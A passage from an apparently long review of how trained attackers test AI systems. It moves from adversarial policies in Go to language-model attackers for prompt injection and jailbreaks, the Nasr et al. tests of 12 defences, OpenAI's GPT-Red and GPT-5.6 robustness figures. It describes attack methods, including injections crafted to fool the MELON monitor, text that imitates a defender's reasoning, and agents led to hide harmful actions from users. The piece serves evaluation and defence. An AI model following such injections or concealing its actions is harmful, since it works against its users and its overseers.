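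Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against the final version, without letting them practise on the versions in between. The first, called "atari" after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move, leaves many of its own stones open to capture while it builds a long, complicated ring. The second, "stall", passes for its first few moves. When KataGo had 512 visits, atari won 81 percent of games and stall won 91 percent, but with 4,096 visits they won only 4 and 5 percent.

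These two attackers had different starting points and styles, and both almost completely failed against KataGo at 4,096 visits. But the ninth attacker won 59 percent of games at that setting and 42 percent at 65,536 visits, although, like the other two, it had never trained against more than 512. Testing only the other two would have suggested that KataGo was nearly safe at 4,096 visits. A low score at high search can mean that the weakness is gone, or that the attacker learned a version of the attack that search happens to detect.

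The researchers could not tell from the atari attacker's progress whether more training would have helped. Its win rate had levelled off, but the original ring attacker's win rate had also levelled off before suddenly improving.

### Go since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, describe a more recent defence that changes the network in a different way, by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied from the ring attacker. The attack's success rate was 70 percent against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against theirs. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a static test, the kind of test on which the May 2023 version of KataGo had looked almost perfect.

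KataGo has since moved to transformers too. According to the project's training site, its first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, it began generating training games with transformers in late August, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The ratings come entirely from games between KataGo networks, and the site warns that this may inflate them slightly. A network could therefore rank first while keeping a weakness that all its rivals share. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was a different, much less thoroughly trained network, so their 78 percent figure doesn't carry over to the new ones. Their result does show that switching to a transformer is not enough by itself to remove the ring weakness.

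### How far the results reach

These experiments give several counterexamples to each inference. The first fails even when the attacker trained on the current version of the system, and the second fails for opponents with less skill, less training or less access. The experiments don't show how often the inferences fail, because researchers looked for attacks that worked and published the cases where they found them. Some orderings did hold. In the nine rounds, for example, each attacker that beat its own version of KataGo also beat all the earlier versions.

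An attacker could practise against each of these victims for thousands of GPU-days without the victim changing. The operator of an online service could prevent that. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning while the attacker does. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, also found that retraining a victim against known attackers was not enough. They suggest updating the victim periodically or having it switch between varied policies.

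Ma and colleagues also extend the attacks beyond two players, pitting a team of attackers against a team of victims. The attackers can see only part of what is happening, so the researchers train a separate policy for each number of victims an attacker might see at once and switch between these policies during the game. This worked better than the standard method of training a single attacker policy against a fixed opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attackers that are neither rivals nor partners of the victim and don't interact with it directly. Adversarial policies are therefore not limited to two-player contests, but neither study establishes how close its attackers come to the worst case.

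The results are harder to extend to games in which the players share a goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes an experiment with a game in which players earn rewards by collecting coins. An attacker trained to minimise the victim's reward collected none, and every victim scored zero. That may be the true worst case, but good and bad victims get the same score, so the test can't show which is safer. Testing an email assistant would have the same problem if the attacker class included someone who could delete the whole inbox, because every assistant would then fail to summarise the messages.

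The paper's solution is to allow only attackers whose behaviour would make sense with some possible partner. In a cooking game based on Overcooked, where two players share a small kitchen, such an attacker exposed a victim that relied on both players moving clockwise around each other. When the attacker didn't move that way, the players blocked each other and no cooking got done. A developer could fix this specific fault in the victim, but not a failure caused by a partner that refuses to play.

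Games also have rules that decide who won, so they need no grader, but even in Go the scoring needed some care. The pass attacker won through a detail of the scoring. Early in its training, the gift attacker learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to reach positions that looked like wins only because the game had stopped. They changed the rules so that the attacker lost any game that reached the limit, and the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 percent. The share fell to zero only after they penalized the attacker more for reaching the limit than for the heaviest ordinary defeat.

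## Why does attacker training stop short of the worst case?

In Go, researchers could see that some attackers had fallen short because later ones did better against the same program. An evaluator with a single language-model attacker usually has only a training curve that has stopped rising. The curve may have flattened because the system has no weaknesses left to find, but it can also flatten because the attacker never earns a reward, has settled on one style of attack, or has learned to satisfy a faulty grader. The evaluator may also run out of money while the attacker is still improving.

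### Learning from a group of attempts

The usual way to train a language-model attacker is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One training step against the email assistant would go like this.

1. The attacker writes a group of messages, often 16, that all pursue the same goal, such as getting the assistant to forward a document.
2. The assistant reads each message separately, and a grader gives a reward *r* of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
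3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. If μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, each message gets an advantage of (*r* − μ) / σ.
4. The program adjusts the attacker's parameters to make messages with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one message in 16 succeeds, the mean reward μ is 0.0625 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.242. The successful message gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training moves strongly towards the message that worked. If eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

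The advantages are also zero if all 16 succeed, so an attacker that can always get some document forwarded receives no signal to target more damaging ones. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the attacker for drifting from the model it started as, so even perfect training could stop short of the highest possible success rate.

### When every attempt fails

If each message succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure is

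1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁶ − *s*¹⁶.

The attacker learns something from 81 percent of groups when *s* is 10 percent, from 15 percent when *s* is 1 percent, and from only about one group in 600 when *s* is 0.01 percent. The imagined chess attacker that lost every game was an extreme case of this problem.

Attacker training stopped short of the worst case when Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, attacked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They used AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases in which an AI agent doing a simulated task reads text that an attacker has altered. Their attacker, an open model with four billion parameters, made ten attempts at each case. After training directly against either model, it failed in all 5,600 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an evaluator could say with 95 percent confidence that this attacker succeeds less than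 0.06 percent of the time.

Yin and colleagues used a capable training method, PISmith. In an easier test against the older GPT-5-nano, an attacker trained with PISmith succeeded in 95 percent of single attempts, compared with 11 percent for one trained with ordinary GRPO. PISmith encourages more varied attacks when rewards are low and gives extra weight to rare successes, but the extra weight doesn't help when no attack succeeds.

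To solve this, they trained the same attacker on the same tasks against a series of increasingly robust models, starting each stage with the attacker from the stage before. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, followed by the percentage of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
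|---|---|---|
| The tested model only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4 / 1.4 | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3 / 87.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 0.9 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6 / 93.8 | 18.3 / 45.0 |

Starting with an easy target was not enough, because the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini learned to tell the agent to abandon the user's request, an instruction that weak models follow but robust models refuse. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano learned a subtler approach that sometimes worked on Luna. Training against Terra also made the attacker slightly better against Luna, so training only against the system under test may not produce the most dangerous attacker for it.

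Before the Terra stage, Yin and colleagues checked whether the attacker would get any rewards to learn from. They froze it and ran it ten times on each of the 180 training cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. After the Luna stage, the attacker succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts, spread across 6.1 percent of cases, which was enough for training to work. An evaluator can run the same check before starting a full training run. If the attacker never succeeds in the check, a zero success rate after training mostly reflects the lack of rewards and is little evidence of safety.

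The finished attacker also succeeded against six models that it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8 percent of cases against Gemini-3.6-flash, 47.3 percent against GPT-6-Luna, and 95.4 percent against DeepSeek-v4-flash. It succeeded in 87.1 percent of cases against a version of Qwen3.6 with a defence designed to resist adaptive prompt injection. The untrained attacker scored 0.2 percent on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and zero on the other five models. The trained attacker also succeeded against Terra in 29.9 percent of cases on a different benchmark, AgentDojo.

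A transferred attacker can still be far from the best one for its new target. Against Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded in 35.5 percent of cases within ten attempts, and further training against that model raised this to 82.3 percent. Against the newer Muse Spark 1.3, the retrained attacker reached 73.9 percent, compared with 22 percent for the attacker without the further training. The retrained attacker had not trained against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

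### Losing variety

An attacker that does earn rewards may learn only a few ways of earning them. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained jailbreaking attackers with GRPO, and the attackers settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request. The researchers tried two techniques that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

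*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) investigated how an attacker's jailbreaks lose variety during training. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a grader rewarded only success. In one run, the defender stayed frozen. In another, it trained after every two iterations on attacks that had beaten it. A third run repeated that setup with half the learning rate for the attacker, which makes its training steps smaller.

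To measure diversity, Tava used a language model to convert each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar content get similar numbers. The diversity score is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. The success rates below are the share of attacks on a separate set of requests that worked against the original defender.

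| Run | Diversity, iteration 12 | Diversity, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained defender | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Co-trained defender, half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

By iteration 12, the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half of its diversity, while the one facing a co-trained defender had lost about a tenth. By iteration 24, the difference had almost disappeared. Training the defender seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it. Evaluators normally freeze the system they are testing, and the attacker lost diversity fastest against a frozen defender.

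Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. Suppose half the messages in a group are fake invoices, which work 60 percent of the time, and half are calendar invitations, which work 50 percent of the time. The average advantage is then about +0.1 for invoices and −0.1 for invitations, so training gradually eliminates invitations even though they work half the time. Something similar happened in the run with the co-trained defender. In iterations 7 to 11, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16 percent of the attacks, but in the last four iterations it appeared in more than 80 percent. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded 62 percent of the time and the others 52 percent.

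Narrowing is easy to overlook because the attacker's success rate can keep rising. But if the worst attack on the email assistant is an unusual calendar invitation, an attacker that has stopped writing invitations is unlikely to find it. A defender trained against a narrow attacker may also remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender cut the attack success rate on one standard set of harmful requests from 18.8 to 4.7 percent, but on a collection of older role-play jailbreaks the rate fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. The researchers suggest the narrow range of training attacks may be the reason.

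Tava's comparison has only one run per condition. The frozen and co-trained runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 before the defender's first update. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three earlier co-trained runs by Tava. Their diversity at iteration 12 was between 0.70 and 0.76, so the later co-trained run's 0.89 was unusually high and probably exaggerates the effect of freezing the defender. The narrowing is better established, since all three earlier runs ended between 0.61 and 0.63. The proposed cause is still a hypothesis, because Tava never changed the reward to see whether diversity recovered.

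An evaluator can look for narrowing by tracking a diversity score alongside the success rate. Counting repeated phrases is not enough, because in Tava's runs the overlap in three-word phrases between attacks barely changed even as their content converged. The diversity score did fall, though partly because the attacks became longer. Rewarding the attacker for varying its attacks may help. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training and raised it on other kinds, but with some settings training collapsed completely.

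### Rewards for false successes

GRPO reinforces whatever the grader marks as a success. If one message in a thousand works and the grader wrongly passes one failure in a hundred, about ten of every eleven rewarded messages are failures. When the only rewarded message in a group is one of these failures, it gets the advantage of +3.9.

Successful attacks that the grader misses also distort training. If only one message in a group works and the grader misses it, the attacker learns nothing from that group. If two work and the grader misses one, the missed message gets a negative advantage, and training steers the attacker away from a real weakness.

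In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied these errors at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where they train attackers against the safeguards on financial-services models. In one task, the attacker must hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a text so that a detector misses it. An attacker could cheat by leaving the data out, because the detector would then have nothing to find. The training system therefore gives no credit unless the data is present.

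The check for the number can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues compared checking methods on texts from their attacker. One method accepted 5 percent of the texts that lacked the data and rejected 19 percent of those that contained it. Training with that check would leave almost a fifth of the valid attempts unrewarded, possibly including some of the best disguised.

The grader can also count an attack as a success when the target model misbehaved in a different way from the one the attack was meant to cause. Liu and colleagues used the language model Opus 4.8 to judge whether each attack had broken a particular policy. They picked out 274 attacks that Opus had counted as successes even though Opus's explanation suggested some other misbehavior. One of the researchers read all 274 and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Because they chose these cases for looking suspicious, the number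 doesn't show how common the error is.

Another grader, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of these false successes. On a broader set of conversations, however, it recognised only about two-thirds of the successes that Opus had recorded. Opus may have been wrong about some of the rest, but an attacker trained with Jev as the grader would have earned no reward for any that were real. Liu and colleagues compared the graders on stored conversations and did not train a new attacker with a better grader, so their study does not show how much the errors change what an attacker learns.

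If a faulty grader counts failed attacks as successes, the reported success rate can be higher than the attacker's true rate, so it is no longer a reliable lower bound on the worst case. Training on these false successes can also keep the attacker from finding more harmful attacks, so the reported rate may still underestimate the worst case.

A very strict grader can also bring back the problem of missing rewards. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) had eight graders judge the same 900 responses, and they counted between 1.0 and 24.8 percent as successful jailbreaks. If every attack had the same chance of success, an attacker trained with the strictest grader would learn from about 15 percent of its groups of 16 attacks, and one trained with the most lenient from about 99 percent. The graders that reported too few successes were small, so using a small grader to save money could make the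 system look safe and stop the attacker from improving.

Some errors are specific enough to block with a rule. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers to hold conversations, the attackers often started answering the harmful request themselves. The researchers then set one part of the reward to zero whenever a message contained signs of such an answer, including code blocks and numbered lists. A rule like this can also exclude real attacks. For instance, the example Yin and colleagues published from their Terra attacker contains a numbered list.

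To detect a faulty reward, people can rate samples from early and late in the search and check whether the later ones are more harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear increase in human-rated harm as several attacks progressed. But people rated only responses a grader had already flagged, so the result doesn't show whether the number of harmful responses increased. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) did find a clear improvement over its starting method after correcting for false positives, even though its attacker also optimised against an imperfect grader. Adding more automated graders is a weaker check, because on some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the graders agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

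### Running out of budget

Even with a good reward, the evaluator may stop training too early. In Tava's run with half the learning rate, 16 percent of attacks succeeded at iteration 12 and 53 percent at iteration 24. An evaluator whose budget ran out at iteration 12 would have measured less than a third of the later success rate. A success rate that is still rising when training ends is a clear sign that training stopped too early, but a flat one is harder to interpret. In Go, researchers couldn't always tell whether an attacker was stuck in a local minimum or needed more training.

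Budgets limit training most when the target system is expensive to query, and such systems may also be the most robust. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. The attacker they trained against Terra succeeded against Sol within ten attempts in 16.7 percent of the training cases. Against Terra, its success rate on the same measure rose from 6.1 percent to 58.3 percent over training. The result for Sol is therefore probably well below what an attacker trained against Sol would achieve.

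Limiting the number of attempts during the test creates a similar bias. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an attack that revises its prompts reached every goal against qwen3-8B within ten attempts. Against OpenAI's more robust gpt-oss models, most of the improvement came between the 10th and 50th attempts. A ten-attempt limit would have measured the weaker model accurately but made the stronger ones look safer than they were.

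### One format or a single turn

More training can't help an attacker find an attack it has no way to express. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) gave three kinds of attack ten steps per request against the model Qwen3-4B. GCG, which adds a string of characters to the request, succeeded on 36 percent of requests. Choosing at random from eight fixed templates succeeded on 86 percent, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure, succeeded on 98 percent. GCG did worst even though it used by far the most compute, testing 128 candidate strings at every step.

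The format also determined whether safety training appeared to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the model with extra safety training. PAIR's success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent, but GCG's rose from 36 to 67 percent. An evaluator who used only PAIR would have concluded that the training helped, even though it made the model much easier to attack with GCG.

An attacker that sends a single message also misses anything that requires a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained single-message attackers against GPT-4.1, as well as one that could send up to five messages and react to the replies. On one set of harmful requests, the larger single-message attacker succeeded on 79.5 percent and the five-message attacker on 91 percent. The difference was larger against Llama-3.1-8B, which neither had trained on, where the single-message attacker succeeded on 61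 percent and the five-message attacker on 88.5 percent.

Part of that difference may come from having more chances in a conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that if a success on any turn counts, a five-turn conversation should be compared with five separate attempts by a single-message attacker. It instead scores only the final reply, so that each conversation counts as one attempt. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared success on the first attempt and still found more failures in conversations than with single messages, even when some conversations were built from messages that look harmless individually. However, the two sets of attacks were produced by different methods.

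The training curve does not show a gap like this. A single-message attacker's performance can level off at the best result possible with one message, which makes training look complete. The evaluator can detect the gap only by trying another format, and even a short test with an untrained attacker could show that the first format was too narrow.

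## How well do trained attackers test language models?

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were among the first to use one language model to attack another. To find questions that would lead a chatbot to give offensive answers, they had one model write the questions and a classifier judge the chatbot's answers. Before any training, the attacking model got offensive answers to 3.7 percent of its 500,000 questions. Reinforcement learning raised that to more than 40 percent, but 78 percent of the questions then contained the same word.

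A stronger penalty for drifting from the model's original style kept the questions more varied. They were then about as varied as questions written by paid people, and about as good at provoking the chatbot. Of the people's questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the models'. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different failures. If no question had produced an offensive answer, they would have called this evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases".

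Today the targets are often agents that can send emails or edit files, and developers train them to resist attack.

### Twelve defences that had looked secure

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests typically used stored attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they expected to work best against each defence and gave it a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

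The automated attacker used against most of the prompt injection defences is a search program. One language model writes eight candidate attacks at a time, and a second model scores each from 1 to 10 based on the target's response. The program keeps the best candidates of different lengths and styles, gives the first model a selection of them with their scores, and prompts it to write better ones. It stops after 800 queries to the target. The model that writes the attacks is an ordinary copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its parameters never change.

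The table compares this search with a single fixed attack template on simulated office and travel tasks. It shows the percentage of cases in which each attack succeeded against two models, with and without some of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
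| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filters incoming text) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard (filters incoming text) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the template even without a defence, so the template could not have shown whether any defence helped. Against the search, PromptGuard made no difference to this model, while spotlighting prevented over a third of the successful attacks. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini. PIGuard helped both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent.

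The attack on MELON succeeded more often once it was adapted to the defence. MELON runs the agent once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material the agent retrieved. If both runs try to send the same email, the instruction to send it probably came from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking model was told nothing about this check. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a description of MELON, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave normally if its task was only to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

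Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker with GRPO against several other defences. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. Its early attempts against a detector called Data Sentinel all scored badly, but it then found a few that partly worked and improved quickly. The ring attacker in Go similarly improved quickly after a long period of little progress.

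### A crowd against one program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69 percent and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The 100 percent figure is the share of scenarios that at least one person beat. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program had one run. If 200 people each have an independent 2 percent chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 percent, even though each is a poor attacker. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect it would also do much better with several tries.

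Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. These results are too limited to show whether a skilled person is a better attacker than the program.

For a worst-case claim, however, pooling the participants' results makes sense. Anyone who can send a message to the owner of an email assistant can attack the assistant, and the damage is the same whoever succeeds. Participants found working attacks in the nine or so scenarios where the search had found none. Someone who collected the winning entries could reuse them without skill, so 69 percent was probably far below what a single attacker could achieve.

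Only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of participants' submissions to one challenge succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. An evaluator who reported that average success rate would have made the system look almost perfectly safe, even though participants had already broken it.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Unlike the search program in that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-Red was trained to attack. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it using roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

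GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the defender before submitting one. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in a test, and it often sees the probability of each word or word fragment in the defender's output. It can also write programs that generate attacks. In one exercise, the defender had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

A round of training has the following steps.

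1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place to put the attack and a harmful goal. For example, the defender might be answering a question from company files, and the goal might be to make it send a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
3. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, such as one that is too long or doesn't fit the format of the tool response. GPT-Red gets a reward of zero for these.
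4. The program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender continues from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are often not exact opposites. The defender's reward also depends on how well it does the original task, because a defender that refused to open any email would be safe from injections but useless to its owner. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's reward depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The checks also reject attacks that already contain the harmful information and ask only for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

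As the defenders improve, attacks that used to work stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find others. Early in training, it used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it learned to write text that looks like the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continues that text as if it had written it.

In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders. To test whether an attacker would then adapt to each opponent, the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models. Attacks it found against one model often failed against others, which suggests that it was adapting to each model's particular weaknesses.

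OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. These attackers did better against the defender they had trained on but worse against others. That is a drawback for OpenAI, which wants an attacker it can use on its next model. But an evaluator who wants to know the worst case for one finished system should prefer an attacker trained against it, because the strongest attacker has to beat only that system. GPT-Red's broad skill makes it more useful to OpenAI but doesn't make it the most dangerous attacker for any particular model.

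Some results support the inference from strong attackers to weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender during a smaller training run and tested them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so within a single training run, an attacker's general strength was a good guide to how dangerous it was. However, the copies all came from the same model and had the same kind of training, and outside attackers may work quite differently.

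### GPT-Red against human attackers

For a comparison with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent was checking for urgent email, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

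Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded on 84 percent of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded on 13 percent. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that had to submit its first draft did about as well as the people.

This comparison is biased in the opposite direction from the one with the search program. The GPT-Red paper calls these figures average success rates, so the 13 percent seems to describe typical human attacks, not the best that the participants managed together. The participants also ranged from beginners to experts, didn't know which models they were attacking, and could spend their time on any model or scenario. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds and received fewer attempts than the other models. The two studies rank people and programs in opposite orders, but they also count successes differently.

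GPT-Red is clearly a much stronger attacker than the average participant. It has also succeeded outside tests. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

This evidence does not show that GPT-Red would find everything that hundreds of people could find together. In the competition, too, the attempts combined achieved far more than the average attempt. Only 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

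Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an "upper bound" on how vulnerable agents are to single-message attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers usually wouldn't. But this extra information doesn't make the rates an upper bound. It raises what the best attacker could achieve, and the participants may have fallen far short of that. Against GPT-5.1 they evidently did, as GPT-Red's result shows.

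### What "under 4 percent" measures

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

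The result is less surprising given how OpenAI trained the two models. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the test based on GPT-5.6's responses, but the strategies it had learned were ones that worked on older models. In Go, training KataGo on the ring attack stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one. The comparable test for GPT-5.6 would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the defender.

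The 4 percent is also an average over attempts, so it doesn't show whether the successes came from a few scenarios or were spread over many.

Other features of the test make the number too high. For example, it leaves out the deployed model's safeguards and gives GPT-Red more feedback than most real attackers get. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface give an idea of how much safeguards help. The tests used Shade, a trained attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The website SuperAlign reports that safeguards cut Shade's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, a reduction of about a quarter.

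GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in OpenAI's copy of the competition data, apart from one result that the grader got wrong. But these were replays of attacks that people had written for older models, and resisting replays is weak evidence that a model would resist people attacking it directly. In Dziemian and colleagues' own replays, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and those that had worked on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 rarely did. Yet people who attacked Opus directly beat it in about a third of the scenarios. They could see how Opus responded and change their approach, which no one could do in the replays against GPT-5.6.

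Replaying attacks is more informative when the attacks have beaten a robust model and are tried on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' collection that had beaten Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

### Attacks that GPT-5.6 had not seen

The best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general comes from attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of its training. Wallace and colleagues ranked one collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on an earlier model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests.

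GPT-5.6 became more robust on these tests during training even though its training did not include the attacks, so it had learned more than a list of known tricks. But it still failed between 11 and almost 50 percent of the tests, far more than the 4 percent in the competition's scenarios. This is partly because OpenAI deliberately reserved strong attacks for these tests, and grading errors can add some false failures. Still, the 4 percent figure alone would have led a reader to expect a much better result.

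The table lists the main tests of GPT-5.6 against prompt injections in outside material. The tests use different scenarios, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| Attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | No, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | It could revise drafts, but had no new training | Under 4% of attempts |
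| Known attacks on search and function calls (Sol) | No, stored | 9% |
| Attacks, tasks and areas held back from training | No, stored | 11% to just under 50% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker, after training against Terra | Yes, through training | 18% of attempts |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker, after training against Luna | Yes, through training | 66% of attempts |

The 9 percent comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. Those stored attacks succeeded more often than GPT-Red did, although GPT-Red could revise its drafts and they were fixed. The difference may only reflect scenarios that were harder for the defender, but it is a reason not to treat GPT-Red's score as a limit on what simpler attackers can do.

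The last two rows are the closest available equivalent to retraining the attacker in Go. Terra and Luna are the two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. The attacker is the small open model that was first trained on easier targets.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's measurement because the tasks were different, but they show that "under 4 percent" is not a general limit on the success rate of prompt injections against GPT-5.6. An attacker with far fewer resources than GPT-Red did much better on other tasks after training against models from the same family. How an attack arrives also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that in results OpenAI later added to the system card, attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

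### Jailbreaks and outside testers

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images than on other attacks, and the jailbreak results for GPT-5.6 are correspondingly less impressive. OpenAI tested the model with attackers that probe it and change their strategy over a conversation, and found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. The gains against prompt injection had not carried over to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on versions released for ChatGPT in August, again found jailbreak resistance comparable to earlier models.

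GPT-Red's limited practice with conversations could matter a great deal. The testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks against the earlier GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent of the time in conversations with several turns, according to VentureBeat.

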